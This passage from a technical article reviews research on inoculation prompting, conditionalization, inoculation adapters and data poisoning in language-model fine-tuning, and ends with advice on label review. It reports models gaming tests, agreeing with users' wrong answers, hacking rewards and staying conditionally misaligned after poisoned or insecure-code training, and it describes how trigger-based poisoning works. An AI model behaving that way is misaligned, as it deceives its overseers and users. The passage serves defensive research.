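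Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, express the idea as a formula. After training with the instruction and testing without it, the change in a trait is

k × (level of the trait in the training data − level that the instruction produces before training),

where k is the share of the change that carries over once the instruction is gone. Suppose a trait has a level of 10 in the original model and 90 in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it by 80. If the instruction already produces a level of 70, training has to add only 20, so with k = 1 the model ends at 30. Like the rule for linear models, this multiplies the gap between the data and the current prediction by the share that takes effect.

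The formula predicts that instructions which produce more of the trait before training should suppress it better afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57 for code that passes only the given test, 0.57 for agreeing with a user's wrong answers, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In one model, none of the instructions produced any test-cheating before training, yet some still reduced it afterwards. Checking how often an instruction produces the trait before training can therefore miss effective instructions, perhaps because an instruction can make a response more probable without making it common enough to appear in a sample.

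The instruction can also affect traits we want to keep. When the data were both playful and brief, an instruction to be brief removed almost all the learned brevity and kept most of the playfulness. But when the data were both empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also prevented the model from learning empathy, because playful responses tend to be empathetic.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) relate inoculation to data filtering in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. In their account, training adds a term to the log-probability of a response for each trait that the data favour. In inoculation, the prompt already supplies the term for an unwanted trait, so the weights don't need to change to supply it. Filtering removes the data that favour the trait. The account assumes that traits are independent, but playfulness and empathy are not. They tested the account by adding traits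 such as overconfidence to 5% of a language model's fine-tuning data. Inoculation substantially reduced the traits, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad ones.

### How much of the effect depends on the prompt

A model might instead learn the trait fully but express it only when the prompt resembles the training prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization, and they looked for it in seven experimental setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If it occurs, training with even an irrelevant instruction should suppress traits when the instruction is absent during testing. This happened in most setups, and statements such as "Honey never spoils" sometimes worked as well as a real inoculation prompt. But in the test with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant instructions made the traits spread further.

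Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings, which makes it harder for the model to associate a trait with particular words. This usually restored some of the wanted trait, but often restored the unwanted one too. They conclude that conditionalization explains only part of the effect, and that how much it explains depends heavily on the setup. Each data point came from a single training run, so small differences between instructions may be noise.

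In the formula, conditionalization means a low k for every trait. Wichers and colleagues measured k in 32 cases and found it close to 1, which seems to conflict with the irrelevant-instruction results. Their dataset had fewer than 2,000 examples, while Riché and Warncke used about 10,000 in a similar setup. Riché and Warncke also found that irrelevant instructions suppressed traits more as the dataset grew. Dataset size might explain the difference, although the two groups also used different models.

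Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the reduced-surprise explanation in *Inoculation Adapters*. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the unwanted trait, attached it while fine-tuning the rest of the model, and then removed it. The adapter lowered the loss at the start of fine-tuning, as the explanation predicts. Unlike inoculation prompts, it also suppressed traits that instructions couldn't produce, such as writing French in an unfamiliar cipher. Adapters suppressed unwanted traits well across nine setups, but the uncertainty was too large to establish how much better they were than inoculation prompts overall.

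Inoculation has already been used in practice. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study of production reinforcement learning in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) by 75–90%. However, the suppressed trait can return in contexts that standard tests don't cover.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models still behaved badly when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own responses or including its reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the unwanted behaviour, and found that the model often still showed that behaviour when the instruction was negated or an English synonym replaced the word.

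Similarity in the model's features seems to matter most here, as it did for neighbours in earlier sections. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best brought back a suppressed behaviour were those that put the model in an internal state close to the one from training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, found for two behaviours in one family of models.

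Diluting bad data with good data has the same limitation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations:

| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts asking for code format |
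|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

The ordinary conversations evidently taught the model how to behave in conversations, but had much less effect on how it responded to prompts that looked like code. This resembles the earlier result that an example's leverage depends on how many other examples share its direction, not on the size of the whole dataset.

The same reasoning might explain a 2025 finding that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents can affect language models of very different sizes. If a trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, extra clean text contains nothing to contradict them. This explanation is plausible but not established, and a direct test would be to add harmless documents containing the trigger and measure how many more poisoned ones the attack then needs.

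### Where to spend labels and human review

When we start labelling a new dataset, we should first label typical examples from as many different groups as possible. Once the model predicts those well, further labels are more useful on examples with high leverage. If the features are fixed, we can calculate leverage before paying for any labels.

Reviewers checking existing labels should look first for the mistakes that change the model most. A wrong label usually does more damage on an isolated example than on one with correctly labelled near-duplicates, so reviewers should start with isolated examples whose labels a model fails to predict when trained without them. These will include both wrong labels and correct labels on rare examples. A person can often tell the two apart by looking at the example, so this is a good use of reviewers' time.

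Grouping near-duplicates before the review also helps, because one decision can then apply to every copy. Copies with conflicting labels are worth reviewing early, since at least one label is probably wrong.

For fine-tuning data, reviewers should look for unwanted traits that recur in a recognisable context, even a rare one. Dubiński and colleagues still found conditional misalignment when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Random sampling can miss smaller groups. If one example in 1,000 contains a trigger, a reviewer who reads 100 random examples has only about a 10% chance of finding any. Sampling from each cluster of similar prompts gives a better chance. Once reviewers have identified a trait, developers can filter it out or inoculate against it. They should then test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the affected training data.
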